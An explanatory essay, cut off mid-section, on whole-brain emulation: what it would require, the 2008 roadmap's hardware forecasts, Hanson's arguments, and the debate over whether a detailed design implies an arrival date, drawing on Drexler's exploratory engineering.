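# How Near Is Whole-Brain Emulation, and What Does a Detailed Design Tell Us About When a Technology Will Arrive?

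## What whole-brain emulation requires, and what counts as a design for it

Whole-brain emulation, informally called uploading, is a proposed way of copying a particular brain into software. Researchers would scan the brain in fine detail, build a computer model from the scan and run the model, which should behave much as the original brain would have. No one has done this for any animal. Most discussion starts from a roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), which grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviewed what had changed since the roadmap.

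People who accept the roadmap's description of the task still disagree about timing. Some infer that emulation is decades away, some think centuries more likely, and others think no date can be inferred from a design of this kind. To judge between these views, we need some idea of what the technology would consist of and how complete the existing design is. Whether an emulation would be conscious, or the same person as the original, is a separate question.

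### Neurons, synapses and the connectome

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, according to the 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*. A neuron is a cell that adds up incoming signals until its voltage crosses a threshold, then sends an electrical pulse, or spike, down its output fibre. At a synapse, the junction with another neuron, the spike makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire. A connectome is a map of the neurons and the synapses that join them. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, describes it as a matrix in which the entry A<sub>ij</sub> is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i, sometimes with a plus or minus sign for excitation or inhibition. An emulation also needs the exact strength of each synapse, the delay before a signal takes effect and the electrical properties of each neuron,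 none of which are in the matrix.

### Simulation and emulation

A simulation matches what a system does, and an emulation does this by reproducing the causes inside the system, at some chosen level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom define both formally. Suppose a brain in state x(t) receives inputs I, moves to state x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and produces output O(t) = g(x(t)). A program with state X and rules F and G simulates the brain if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the brain only if F is also the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

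Taken strictly, the definition is too demanding. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that a tiny initial error grows until the model and the original diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. The emulation would then do something the original might have done, though perhaps not what it actually did.

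Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. If a user asks about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, the model will most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would recover the memory or report that there was none.

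The number of neurons in a model is a poor guide to which kind it is. Schons (2025), in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, describes a model by Jianfeng Feng of Fudan University with 86 billion simulated neurons, which ran on 14,012 graphics processors about 120 times slower than life. Feng's team based the wiring on an MRI scan of Feng's own brain, and a cubic millimetre of MRI image averages over tens of thousands of neurons. The individual connections in the model are therefore not Feng's. Schons asks much more of a faithful emulation:

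- a verified wiring diagram of every neuron
- varied cell types, including cells other than neurons
- growth and pruning of connections
- neurons modelled in several compartments
- interacting chemical systems that modulate the neurons
- timing to the millisecond
- a virtual body

No existing model has all seven features. Zanichelli and colleagues treat a similar list as only a minimum requirement, because a model could have every feature on it and still predict the brain's behaviour badly.

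### The steps of an emulation

Researchers first record activity in a living brain, using either electrodes, which detect individual spikes but sample at most a few thousand neurons, or fluorescent indicators, which cover far more neurons but usually at only 1 to 30 frames per second. They can also switch chosen neurons on or off with light to separate cause from correlation. The recordings help set the model's parameters and are later used to test it. Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to prevent researchers from recording every neuron in a mammal's brain for the foreseeable future. A human emulation would have to get most of the missing information from the scan, or from what researchers have learned about other brains.

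Scanning destroys the brain, so preservation comes first. Technicians fix the tissue with chemicals that hold its structure. This only makes sense if a brain with no electrical activity still contains its memories, and there is decent evidence that it does. *Structural brain preservation* cites operations in which surgeons cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity stops, with no major effect on long-term memory or personality. Short-term memory may well be lost.

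The standard scanning method is to cut the tissue into slices tens of nanometres thick and image each with an electron microscope, which shows shapes very well but reveals very little about chemistry. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue in a gel until an ordinary light microscope can resolve the synapses, and lets researchers attach fluorescent labels to chosen proteins.

Scan interpretation turns the images into a model. Software aligns the slices, traces each neuron through them and finds the synapses, and people correct the places where it has wrongly split one neuron or merged two. The model also needs the electrical properties of each neuron and synapse, which no image shows directly. A neuron's shape may be enough to infer them. The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung has proposed that the human brain has only a few hundred types of neuron, and that a neuron's shape reveals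 its type. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* argues instead that dozens of kinds of membrane protein affect how a neuron processes signals, and that a scan must measure how densely each is packed. Schons points to an experiment on mouse cortex by Holler and colleagues in which the size of a synapse predicted its strength. This supports inferring function from structure, but it is unclear how far the result extends to other brain regions, individuals or species.

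Running the model takes a computer and a set of update rules, which specify how neurons and synapses change over time. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that the builders need these local rules and the scan, but not a theory of how the whole brain produces thought. Similarly, a programmer can write an emulator for an old games console without knowing how any particular game works. They concede that the builders need some understanding, at least to tell which data matter and to recognise when the model has gone wrong.

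The model also needs a body and surroundings, so that it has something to sense and something to move. Sandberg and Bostrom thought this was one of the easier parts. When they wrote, a mechanical model of the human body with 200 bones and more than 300 degrees of freedom already ran on an ordinary workstation.

Finally, researchers check the emulation against the original. They can compare its activity with recordings they did not use to fit it, and its behaviour with the animal's. Sandberg and Bostrom propose a sharper test, in which researchers train an animal before scanning it and see whether the emulation retains the trained response. If the emulation fails a test, the fault may lie in any earlier step, and the researchers may have to collect data they had not thought they needed.

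### Levels of detail and scale separation

This leaves open how detailed the model must be. Sandberg and Bostrom use a ladder of eleven levels, from whole mental functions at the top to quantum interactions at the bottom. Like nearly everyone in the field, they hope that below some level the details stop mattering. This is called scale separation, and it means that a system's large, slow behaviour depends on its small, fast behaviour only through a few summary quantities. Computers have this property, so one can emulate a chip by tracking its bits and ignoring the currents in its transistors, but turbulent fluids do not. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible if brains lack it too.

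No one has proved whether an emulation must simulate individual molecules. Stimulating a single neuron can sometimes change an animal's decision about what it senses, so small disturbances do sometimes grow into large ones, but this doesn't show that individual molecules matter. An emulation could plausibly stop at the level of the synapse, where a simple rule for signal strength might replace the chemistry.

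The level of detail an emulation needs largely determines the computing resources it requires. The table gives Sandberg and Bostrom's rough estimates for emulating a human brain in real time. Each level includes the details modeled in the levels above it.

| Level | What the model adds | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Spiking network | Firing properties and synaptic states | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ |
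| 5. Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages in compartments of each neuron | 10,000 | 10²² |
| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters | 1 million | 10²⁵ |
| 7. Proteome | Protein concentrations and gene expression | 10 million | 10²⁶ |
| 8. Protein complexes | The states of protein complexes | 100 million | 10²⁷ |
| 10. Single molecules | The position of every molecule | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ |

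The level 5 figure comes from multiplying 10¹⁵ compartments by 1,000 operations per step and 10,000 steps per second. It depends heavily on the number of compartments per neuron, which Sandberg and Bostrom assumed to be about ten thousand. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* reports a newer estimate of 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, using five compartments per neuron. That is almost a thousand times lower, though both estimates are for electrical models of the same brain.

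Adding detail to the model raises the cost of scanning as well as computing, because every quantity in the model needs a value from somewhere. If the model needs only wiring and synapse size, one pass with an electron microscope may be enough. If it also needs the amounts of twenty proteins at each synapse, technicians must stain and image the tissue in several rounds, and the cost of collecting the data rises roughly in proportion to the number of rounds.

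An informal poll at the Oxford workshop favoured levels 4 to 6, with scans at a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists, of whom 70.5% agreed that long-term memory lies mainly in connections and synaptic strengths rather than in molecular detail. A majority also ruled out the atomic features of molecules, but there was still no consensus on what a scan would have to capture between those two levels of detail. Only 7% to 12% of the people invited took part, so the percentages are rough, but the low response rate is unlikely to explain the lack of agreement. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, Jeffrey Brown, who builds AI tools for brain mapping at MIT, also says that the field does not agree on what "good enough" would mean.

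### Different targets

People use "brain emulation" for projects that vary widely in difficulty. The easiest targets are small animals such as the worm *C. elegans*, with 302 neurons, and the fruit fly, with about 140,000. Researchers can breed them in any number, alter their genes and compare many individuals, which they can't do freely with people. Even so, no one has finished emulating one. In September 2026, after a run of popular demonstrations built on a fly connectome, Mineault pointed out that "we have not uploaded flies".

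Running a generic human brain for a few seconds is a larger undertaking, but the builders could simplify it by using typical human wiring and holding the strength of every synapse fixed. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* calls this the frozen-weights approximation and predicts that behaviour would stay plausible for seconds or minutes. The model could respond to its immediate surroundings but could not form new memories.

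Emulating a particular person who keeps learning is much harder. The scan has to capture that person's own wiring, and the model needs update rules for every timescale on which a brain changes. Synapses change strength briefly within a second or so and more lastingly over minutes and hours, while whole connections grow and vanish over days and weeks. Slower changes involve more molecular machinery and are less well understood.

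Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed experts on copying an individual, asking whether an ideally preserved animal brain could in theory be used to make an emulation with the original's long-term memories. The median answer was a 40% chance if researchers had recordings only from other members of the species, and 62% if they had also recorded from that same animal. For a human, the realistic case is the first, with recordings only from other people. A date for "brain emulation" therefore means little unless the forecaster says which target it is for.

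### From idea to machine

A technology passes through several stages before it is used, and much of the disagreement about emulation is over how much we can infer from one stage about the next. A technology starts as an idea, and someone may then calculate that physics allows it. A conceptual design describes how the machine would work if built. A roadmap lists the capabilities the design needs, their order, their present state and what remains uncertain. An enabling blueprint describes the machine in enough detail for a competent engineer to build it without further research. After that come a prototype and a working product. The order can vary, since inventors sometimes build a prototype by trial and error before anyone can write the blueprint.

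Emulation is past the idea stage. The calculation from physics is conditional, holding that if everything a brain does is physically computable, then some computer can do it too. Sandberg and Bostrom add that this does not show that the computation is practical. There are also conceptual designs. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) describes an influential one that Kenneth Hayworth proposed in 2010. He suggested embedding a preserved brain, slicing it, scanning the slices with electron microscopes and building the emulation from the images. Critics objected that such a scan would contain no molecular information.

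The 2008 roadmap divides the work into scanning, translating the scan into a model, and simulation, and breaks these down into some twenty narrower capabilities. Sandberg and Bostrom called emulation "currently only a theoretical technology", and they tried to meet the writer Nick Szabo's standard for such proposals, which is a falsifiable design that lists its untested assumptions and the experiments that would test them. Their list of uncertainties includes whether scale separation occurs, which level of detail is right, and how much of a neuron's function one can deduce from its image.

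Those same uncertainties are why no one has an enabling blueprint. A blueprint would have to specify which molecules to label, how to convert an image of a synapse into numbers and which update rules to program. Zanichelli and colleagues still count the question of which biological details matter among the field's central unsolved problems. Researchers have built prototypes of parts of the process, and models of small animals that reproduce some of their behaviour, but no prototype of a complete emulation.

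Calling emulation possible means that no law of nature forbids it. Calling it feasible with known methods means that existing techniques would be enough if somebody paid to use them on a sufficient scale. Calling it near also makes a prediction about money, people and the speed of research.

In practice, some of these claims can hold while others fail. Imaging a whole human brain with electron microscopes is feasible with known methods, because laboratories already perform each of the operations involved. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that the job would take 30 to 40 million slices, 190,000 microscope-years and about $100 billion, so nobody is about to do it. The worm's nervous system is tiny, any laptop could hold the model, and its wiring diagram was published in 1986. But we don't know enough about how its neurons and synapses behave, and a larger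 budget for microscopes and computers would not by itself supply that knowledge.

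## The case that a detailed roadmap puts emulation decades away, not centuries

Some people think the 2008 roadmap is detailed enough to show roughly when emulation will arrive. They argue that researchers know what an emulation has to do and which capabilities it needs, and that most of these are improving. Engineers have rarely, if ever, needed centuries to build something they understood this well. The case draws on the roadmap, the work of the economist Robin Hanson, and a 2012 online exchange about the history of technology.

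### The roadmap as an argument about time

Sandberg and Bostrom start by claiming that emulation seems to have "a well-defined goal", which researchers could reach by extrapolating current technology. They contrast it with artificial intelligence, which in 2008 had no clear measure of how far it was from success.

Researchers can track progress toward emulation at any time by checking which milestones they have reached. The first are an inventory of the brain's parts and a complete scan, which together give a database of every part in a particular brain. A model made from the database might first produce basic activity such as sleep or waking, then the full behaviour and learning ability of the species, and finally activity that resembles one individual's brain more than any other. A second series of milestones is based on the species being emulated, from worms to insects or snails, then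 mice, larger mammals and people.

But knowing what work remains doesn't mean emulation is near. Researchers still haven't finished emulating a worm, even with a detailed roadmap, while AI has since come into everyday use without a roadmap of this kind.

The roadmap assumes that the builders need no theory of the whole brain. This matters for timing because nobody can predict when such a theory will arrive, whereas measuring the brain's parts is closer to ordinary engineering. For example, if brains bind related concepts through synchronised rhythms, and those rhythms arise from the properties of neurons and their connections, an accurate model of the neurons and connections will produce the rhythms even if its programmers don't know about them.

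The builders can also use more computing power to make up for gaps in understanding. A model of whole brain regions needs a small amount of very complex information about what each region does, while a model of molecules needs a vast amount of simple information about where they are. If neuroscientists can't find a short rule for how a synapse behaves, the builders can simulate its chemistry instead, using a finer scan and a bigger computer. Some gaps in theory then delay emulation by a roughly predictable time. This only works if someone knows the chemistry. Sandberg and Bostrom list among their assumptions that researchers understand the parts at the lowest level of the model well enough to simulate them accurately.

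The roadmap extrapolates the price of computing to estimate when computers will be powerful enough for emulation. Processing power per dollar was growing tenfold every 3.7 years on its supercomputer figures, and every 6.4 years on its more cautious figures for ordinary computers. The table shows the earliest year in which each trend would let a $1 million machine emulate a human brain in real time.

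| Level of the model | Supercomputer trend | Ordinary-computer trend |
|---|---|---|
| Spiking network | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrophysiology | 2033 | 2068 |
| Metabolome | 2044 | 2087 |
| Proteome | 2048 | 2093 |
| Protein complexes | 2052 | 2100 |
| Single molecules | 2111 | 2201 |

A budget of $1 billion would bring these dates forward by 11 years on the faster trend and 19 on the slower one. Even on the slower trend, a project with that budget could afford an electrical model by 2049. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if electrical models are enough, human emulation should be possible before mid-century.

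By the same arithmetic, if the model needs a thousand times more computing than assumed, the hardware arrives only 11 or 19 years later. This is probably the best reason for thinking in decades, because a forecaster can know little about the right level of detail and still get a usable date for the hardware.

This forecast requires computing power to keep growing exponentially, and growth has slowed. Liu and Writer, in a video script that follows the roadmap, note that the top supercomputer of 2023 was a thousand times more powerful than that of 2008. That is a tenfold gain every five years, compared with one every 3.7 years between 1993 and 2008. Even at the slower rate, the largest machine would reach the 10²² operations per second of the roadmap's electrical model in the early 2040s. Sufficient hardware by mid-century therefore remains plausible, at least for a project with sole use of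 the world's best computer.

Scanning and interpretation have no comparable growth curves. Sandberg and Bostrom sort the capabilities by who has a reason to pay for them. Faster computers and better virtual environments have mass markets. Microscopes, image processing and models of neurons depend on research funding, which is smaller and less certain. Hardly anyone outside emulation needs to handle huge numbers of tissue blocks or infer a neuron's electrical properties from its image. Sandberg and Bostrom call this last group the hardest to forecast, so their dates cover the least doubtful part of the roadmap.

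They do give some reasons for optimism about the rest. Most of the capabilities can advance in parallel, without waiting for a single breakthrough. Once researchers have an automated process that turns a small piece of tissue into a working model, they can scale it up to larger brains, and money speeds up scaling more reliably than it speeds up understanding. *Building Brains on a Computer*, a newer roadmap by Schons, cites a 2023 estimate from the Wellcome Trust for mapping the 70 million neurons of a mouse. Imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million, and paying people to correct the software's tracing would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. Better software could remove most of that cost, but we can't predict from price trends when it will arrive.

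Believers in a near date also argue that the lack of any animal emulation so far need not mean a human one is far off. If computing power is the last capability to mature, we should see emulations of steadily larger animals before the first human one. But if interpretation matures last, the necessary microscopes and computers will already exist, and researchers could go from simple to complex brains quite suddenly. In that case, we could infer little from the lack of a worm emulation about how far off a human one is, and even less about when the interpretation problem will be solved, which is what a forecaster would then need to know.

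### Hanson's three technologies

Hanson (1994) made a similar case in *If Uploads Come First*, fourteen years before the roadmap. He imagined that computers might match the brain's power well before programmers could write software with human-level intelligence. People could then get such software by copying it from a brain. He compared this to porting a program to a new kind of computer, which a programmer can do without understanding the program, as long as they understand the language it is written in. For the brain, the "language" is the behaviour of small units such as synapses, cells or clusters of cells.

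Hanson argued that a "good enough" model of each unit should exist. Physics and biochemistry are local, so a unit interacts with its surroundings in a limited number of ways, and brain states are stable against small disturbances, so a model need not get every detail right. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Why Brain Emulation is Coming Sooner Than Many Think* similarly argues that the brain is unlikely to rely on the details of individual molecules, because it is noisy and has a lot of redundancy. Both arguments are reasonable grounds for expecting a workable model to exist, but not for estimating how long it would take to find. Hanson himself wrote that it may be hard to find.

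In a talk at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, Hanson (2012), in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, reduced the requirements to three:

- many fast, parallel computers
- scans of brains at fine spatial and chemical resolution
- good enough models of every type of brain cell, covering how it turns incoming signals into outgoing ones and how its internal state changes

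With all three, builders could fit a model to each scanned cell and connect the models the way the cells were connected. None of the three has to be perfect, so the task looks more like engineering than like completing neuroscience.

If emulation needs all three, it arrives when the slowest of them does:

T<sub>emulation</sub> = max(T<sub>computers</sub>, T<sub>scanning</sub>, T<sub>cell models</sub>)

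A good forecast for computers therefore gives only the earliest possible date for emulation. Suppose computers are ready in 2045 and scanning in 2055. Emulation arrives in 2055 if the cell models are ready in 2050, but not until 2150 if the models take that long. Sandberg later turned the roadmap's parts into conditions of this sort and assigned them probabilities in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014).

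In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson told Horgan that engineers need to understand only how each type of cell processes signals. He pointed out that people have already made working replacements for many of the systems that exchange signals with the brain, such as eyes, ears and hands. These precedents are encouraging, although such devices don't have to reproduce a particular person's memories and skills.

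Hanson is less definite about dates than about the list of technologies. In the 2012 talk he declined to discuss timing. In the interview he said that none of the three technologies was good enough yet, but that all probably would be within roughly a century. Lee (2011), in *Emulation, Simulation, and the Human Brain*, understood him to mean the next few decades, and rejected the prediction because he doubted that anyone could ever make an equivalent copy in software. In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson supposed that ordinary AI would take about three centuries and considered a case in which emulations appear halfway, after about 150 years. That was only an illustration, and progress in AI has long since made the three-century figure obsolete. But it shows that someone can accept the three-technology argument without predicting emulation within decades.

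### The 2012 exchange

The historical part of the case comes from an argument among readers of the blog post *Brain Preservation* (jefftk, 2012). In it, jefftk asked whether it makes sense to freeze people's brains after death in the hope that someone will later scan and emulate them. After readers objected to the post's original claim about when emulation might arrive, jefftk weakened it to say that emulation, if it is possible at all, "may be several hundred years away".

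One commenter thought that people simply say "hundreds of years" about any technology that seems very complicated. The commenter doubted that anyone had ever conceived of a specific technology, with some understanding of how it would work, and then taken hundreds of years to make it. People had worked on flight for centuries, but for most of that time they had guessed at solutions instead of studying the problem scientifically. Most technology dates from the last 200 years, and the first industrial research laboratory was less than 140 years old at the time. The slow progress of earlier centuries was therefore a poor guide to how long a modern research effort would take.

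When jefftk asked for an alternative estimate, a commenter gave less than a 5% chance that emulating a human brain while preserving what matters about it is impossible. If it is possible, the commenter would be quite surprised if it took less than 5 or more than 100 years of technological development. The commenter reasoned that a "reasonable roadmap" existed and that other technologies, such as nanotechnology, could provide massive shortcuts. Sandberg and Bostrom had also mentioned nanotechnology as a possible faster route to scanning, but left its likelihood and timing out of their analysis.

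This range is wide, and its upper end is much later than the roadmap's mid-century date. Nobody can score the forecast precisely either, because "quite surprised" is not a probability. Still, an upper limit of a century contradicts the disputed claim of "several hundred years".

### The argument in premises

Put together, the roadmap, Hanson's argument and the exchange give something like this:

1. At some level of detail above the single molecule, a brain's behaviour depends on its parts, their connections and the local rules they follow. (About brains.)
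2. Researchers can learn those rules, and read the state of each part from a scan, without a theory of the whole brain. (About brains.)
3. The roadmap includes every major capability that emulation needs, and researchers can develop each one by extending methods they already have. (About brains and the tools for studying them.)
4. Since organised research began, nobody has taken hundreds of years to build a specific technology whose workings they understood. (About history.)
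5. Future technologies will be like past ones in this respect. (About history.)
6. What we know about emulation counts as understanding its workings, in the sense that the historical claim uses. (About both.)

If emulation is possible and research continues, it will therefore probably arrive within about a century.

The historical premises fill a gap in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, which has a growth curve for computers but none for interpreting scans. If people never take centuries to develop technologies they understand, then interpretation won't take centuries either, even though nobody can say how it will be done.

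But the record is short. If the relevant history began only with the industrial revolution, very few designs are old enough to have been hundreds of years late, and a design from 1900 that still hasn't produced anything might take until 2200. The commenter who posed the historical question admitted that we don't have hundreds of years of meaningful data. The short record is a fair objection to anyone who confidently predicts centuries, but it also weakens the evidence that long delays don't happen.

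Long delays may be hard to recognise. Another commenter suggested that, over hundreds of years, engineers will probably meet an unexpected obstacle and end up with something so different that people no longer connect it with the original idea. Others raised ideas that proved unworkable, which the first commenter counted as a different mistake from underestimating a delay. That distinction is fair, but someone looking at an unfinished technology can't always tell which mistake they are making.

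### Years of development and calendar years

The commenter deliberately gave the range as 5 to 100 years of technological development. Years in which a nuclear war or an anti-scientific dictatorship stopped research would not count. Suppose that development continued from 2012 until 2060, stopped for 40 years after a war, then resumed and produced an emulation in 2140. That would take 128 calendar years but only 88 years of development, which is within the range.

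This sensibly separates how hard a problem is from whether civilisation survives long enough to solve it. But it also makes the forecast harder to test, because we need to know what counts as a pause. The commenter mentioned only catastrophes, but emulation could also be slow because few people work on it. Zanichelli and colleagues put the number worldwide at fewer than 500. If a year of development means a year in which research in general continues, all the years since 2012 count in full. If it means a year of serious effort on emulation, they count for much less, and the upper limit could move many decades later.

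Extra effort can shorten some steps much more than others. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, scanning a human brain in one year would take about 16,000 microscopes, and finishing in one month would take twelve times as many. Preparing the tissue would still take several weeks, no matter how much equipment the laboratory had. Nobody has a similar estimate of how much extra money would speed up the discovery of update rules.

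Calendar years matter most for the people jefftk was writing about, because a frozen brain has to stay cold through wars, depressions and changes of management, whether or not anyone is doing research in the meantime. As jefftk pointed out, very few organisations last even 100 years.

### What counts as understanding

Another reader answered the historical question with "many times", unless the person asking it was going to "weasel" over the words about understanding. Nineteenth-century writers had imagined electrical reanimation and trips to the Moon by cannon, and both ideas had some connection with the science of their time. A third reader replied that Mary Shelley, who wrote *Frankenstein*, did not understand scientifically how to revive the dead, and the first commenter agreed. A critic then responded that the people who eventually achieve emulation might say the same of those who speculate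 about it now.

A defender of the historical argument answered by distinguishing two kinds of error. Jules Verne was right that people could travel to the Moon but wrong about the means, while Shelley's premise was mistaken at a more basic level. If scanning turns out to be far too difficult, or computers stop improving too soon, we will have made Verne's kind of error. We would be making Shelley's only if we were very badly wrong about how brains work. This is a good defence of the claim that emulation is possible, but a weaker defence of the date, because if the roadmap relies on the wrong means, emulation won't arrive until someone develops a method that isn't in it.

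One reader made the more general complaint that understanding comes in degrees. The further back we trace any technology, the less its designers understood it, with no obvious point at which they didn't understand it at all. Without a fixed threshold, the defender can reject each counterexample by saying that its inventors didn't really understand what they were proposing. The reader compared this to the "No True Scotsman" fallacy, in which someone protects a generalisation by redefining its terms whenever an exception turns up.

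The first commenter conceded that the original wording was too loose for other people to tell the argument from that fallacy, but claimed to have a clear idea of what had been meant and to be able to recognise a genuine case. The commenter added that an obvious one would have come to mind before the question was asked. This is unsatisfactory because it leaves the judgement with the person making the claim. The commenter did accept one awkward example, the motorcar, which another reader reckoned took about 120 years to go from an early attempt to a product on sale. That is less than "hundreds of years" but longer than the 100-year limit in the forecast.

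The defender could answer the charge by fixing in advance how well a technology must be understood, but it is hard to find a threshold that helps. If it is enough to know the general principle on which a machine would work, emulation qualifies, but so do many old ideas that took a very long time or never worked. Requiring knowledge of how every essential part behaves would exclude most of the slow cases, but it would also exclude emulation, since nobody yet knows the update rules for a human brain.

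## The case that a design shows what is possible but not when

Other people accept that emulation is possible, and may think well of the roadmap, but don't believe it implies a date. Their argument grew out of an older dispute over molecular nanotechnology, a proposal for machines that would build products by placing molecules one at a time. The engineer K. Eric Drexler developed the idea in the 1980s and published a detailed design in 1992. Robin Hanson later accepted most of the physics but objected to what Drexler inferred about timing. Nick Szabo proposed a test for such designs, and Sandberg and Bostrom adopted it for emulation.

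### Exploratory engineering

Drexler calls his method exploratory engineering. It resembles conceptual design, the first phase of an ordinary engineering project, but as LessWrong's *Exploratory Engineering* explains, its purpose is to learn what future factories could make rather than to make a product. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* quotes Drexler's example of early rocket engineers, who could not yet build a large rocket but knew enough about propulsion and aluminium to be confident that one could reach orbit.

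The method produces a lower bound on what technology can do. Suppose a design obeys known physics and would achieve performance p. The best performance that physics allows, P*, must then be at least as good:

P* ≥ p

A single sound design is enough to establish a lower bound on what is possible, and a better design would only raise it. An upper bound is much harder to prove because it is a claim about every possible design, including those nobody has thought of.

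The bound is only as good as the physics behind it, so Drexler restricts what a designer may assume. Phoenix, in *Science vs. engineering vs. theoretical applied nanotechnology*, quotes the rules from an appendix to Drexler's 1992 book. They exclude any device that would break the second law of thermodynamics or that needs a material stronger than those already known or described by accepted physical models. According to Szabo's *Theoretical Applied Science* (1994), the method leaves out subjects such as wormholes, which depend on physics that is too new, and good long-range weather forecasts, which would need a scientific theory that nobody had.

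Generous safety margins protect the bound against errors in the calculations. Suppose a machine needs a rod that can carry a load of 1 unit. If the designer calculates that the rod can carry 10 units, and this figure could be too high by up to a factor of five, the rod can still carry at least 2. A company selling the machine would want to trim the excess, but an exploratory engineer can make every part bigger or slower than it needs to be. The real machine would probably do better than the design.

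Margins of this kind work for quantities the designer has thought to calculate, but they help less against something overlooked, such as a molecule that reacts in the wrong place. This is one reason the method is more convincing for mechanical parts than for chemistry.

Drexler describes his subject as "the timeless implications of known physical law", as opposed to the consequences of what people do at particular times. Physics already allowed orbital rockets in 1800, when nobody could have built one. A sound design shows that someone could eventually reach a given level of performance, but the calculation doesn't include time, so we can't use it to work out the year. The abstract of Drexler's Oxford lecture (Oxford Martin School, *Inaugural Lecture*, 2011) accordingly offers answers to only a "limited yet illuminating range of questions".

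Drexler has sometimes been just as careful about dates. In a talk reported in Oxford Martin School's *Don’t count on nanotechnology to find the ‘fix’ for C02 emissions* (2014), he warned policymakers not to rely on these technologies, because the time needed to reach them "is unknown". He wrote in an opinion piece that the path "will not be short" and that the greatest obstacles were institutional rather than technical. But he has also given reasons to expect fast progress. According to Foresight Institute's *Lecture by Eric Drexler at Oxford on physical law*, he concluded that scientists already knew enough and now needed to design components, that molecular experiments were quick and cheap by engineering standards, and that better fabrication would speed up later work. These claims may be true, but they don't follow from the lower bound.

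A design can still affect the date by helping people decide what to work on. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) argue that a feasible design for an assembler, a machine that builds things from molecules, should significantly shorten the assembler's development. Engineers could start from the finished machine, ask what simpler machine could build it, and repeat the question until they reached something a present-day laboratory could make. Drexler calls this backward chaining. It can keep researchers from pursuing approaches that lead nowhere, but it doesn't tell them how long each step will take. Freitas and Merkle compare the work to climbing a mountain and warn that glimpsing the summit doesn't mean it is close.

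### Hanson's critique

Hanson made a similar point in *My Critique Of Drexler*, on Overcoming Bias, in about 2013. He called Drexler one of his heroes and thought that little in the 1992 book was likely to be very wrong. But he objected that working out what physics allows "says little about how fast" people will get there. Drexler's conclusions would be consistent with current growth continuing for a few more centuries until it reached the limits of nanotechnology, or with growth slowing tenfold and continuing for millennia.

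Hanson objected that Drexler still wrote as if full nanotechnology would come suddenly, and perhaps soon, and warned that one "shouldn't confuse a clear vision with a short distance". The only argument he could find for this timing was that the finished technology would do many things quickly. He replied that jet planes can circle the world quickly, but this hardly meant that the first industrial nation could take over the world.

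He then guessed that the world had come 10% to 30% of the way to full nanotechnology in the 27 years since Drexler's first book, in 1986, with no noticeable acceleration. He inferred that one to three centuries remained. If a fraction f of the distance took 27 years, then at a steady pace the rest takes 27 × (1 − f)/f years. The table gives the remaining time for three values of f if the pace stays steady, if it has been rising by 3% a year since 1986 and continues to do so, or if it falls to a tenth of its past level.

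| Distance covered by 2013 | Years left at a steady pace | Years left if the pace rises 3% a year | Years left if the pace falls tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 243 | 60 | 2,430 |
| 20% | 108 | 39 | 1,080 |
| 30% | 63 | 28 | 630 |

If progress is steady, Hanson's guess implies a wait of about 60 to 240 years, somewhat less than his range of one to three centuries. To match that range exactly, we would have to have covered between 8% and 21% of the distance. At the optimistic end of his guess, full nanotechnology would arrive in the 2070s, so the guess doesn't rule out a wait of decades.

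The assumption of steady progress matters even more than the starting guess. If the pace had grown by 3% a year, it would have slightly more than doubled between 1986 and 2013, and people might not have noticed, because there is no unit for measuring progress toward nanotechnology. Hanson presented the figures as a guess and asked for more expert estimates. One reader replied that the estimate was reasonable if human minds did the work, but that machine intelligence might speed it up. The calculation is best taken to illustrate how many arrival dates are consistent with the same design.

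Hanson also expects emulations, and thinks the three technologies they need will probably be ready within roughly a century. This is consistent with his warning, because with both nanotechnology and emulation he thinks physics allows the technology, and he gets the date from a separate judgement about the pace of progress. Much of his work on emulations is about what society would be like if they existed, which can be studied without a date. But his warning applies to his own forecast too, since the list of three technologies makes emulation easier to picture, and "roughly a century" is no better measured than his figure for nanotechnology.

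Exploratory engineering is also harder to apply to emulation than to nanotechnology. Drexler could choose stiff, simple parts that were easy to analyse, but people emulating a brain have to reproduce the parts it already has. They can still leave some margin for error by modelling the brain in more detail than necessary. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that early emulations may need to do this, because nobody will yet know which details are safe to leave out. The extra detail protects against using too coarse a model, but not against giving the synapses the wrong values.

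### Szabo's falsifiable design

In 1994 Szabo was enthusiastic about exploratory engineering. He compared it to theoretical computer science, which establishes what is easy, hard or impossible to compute and leaves others to write the programs. He said exploratory engineering was meant to show that nanotechnology could happen, not to predict that it would. He also thought it needed no new scientific discoveries.

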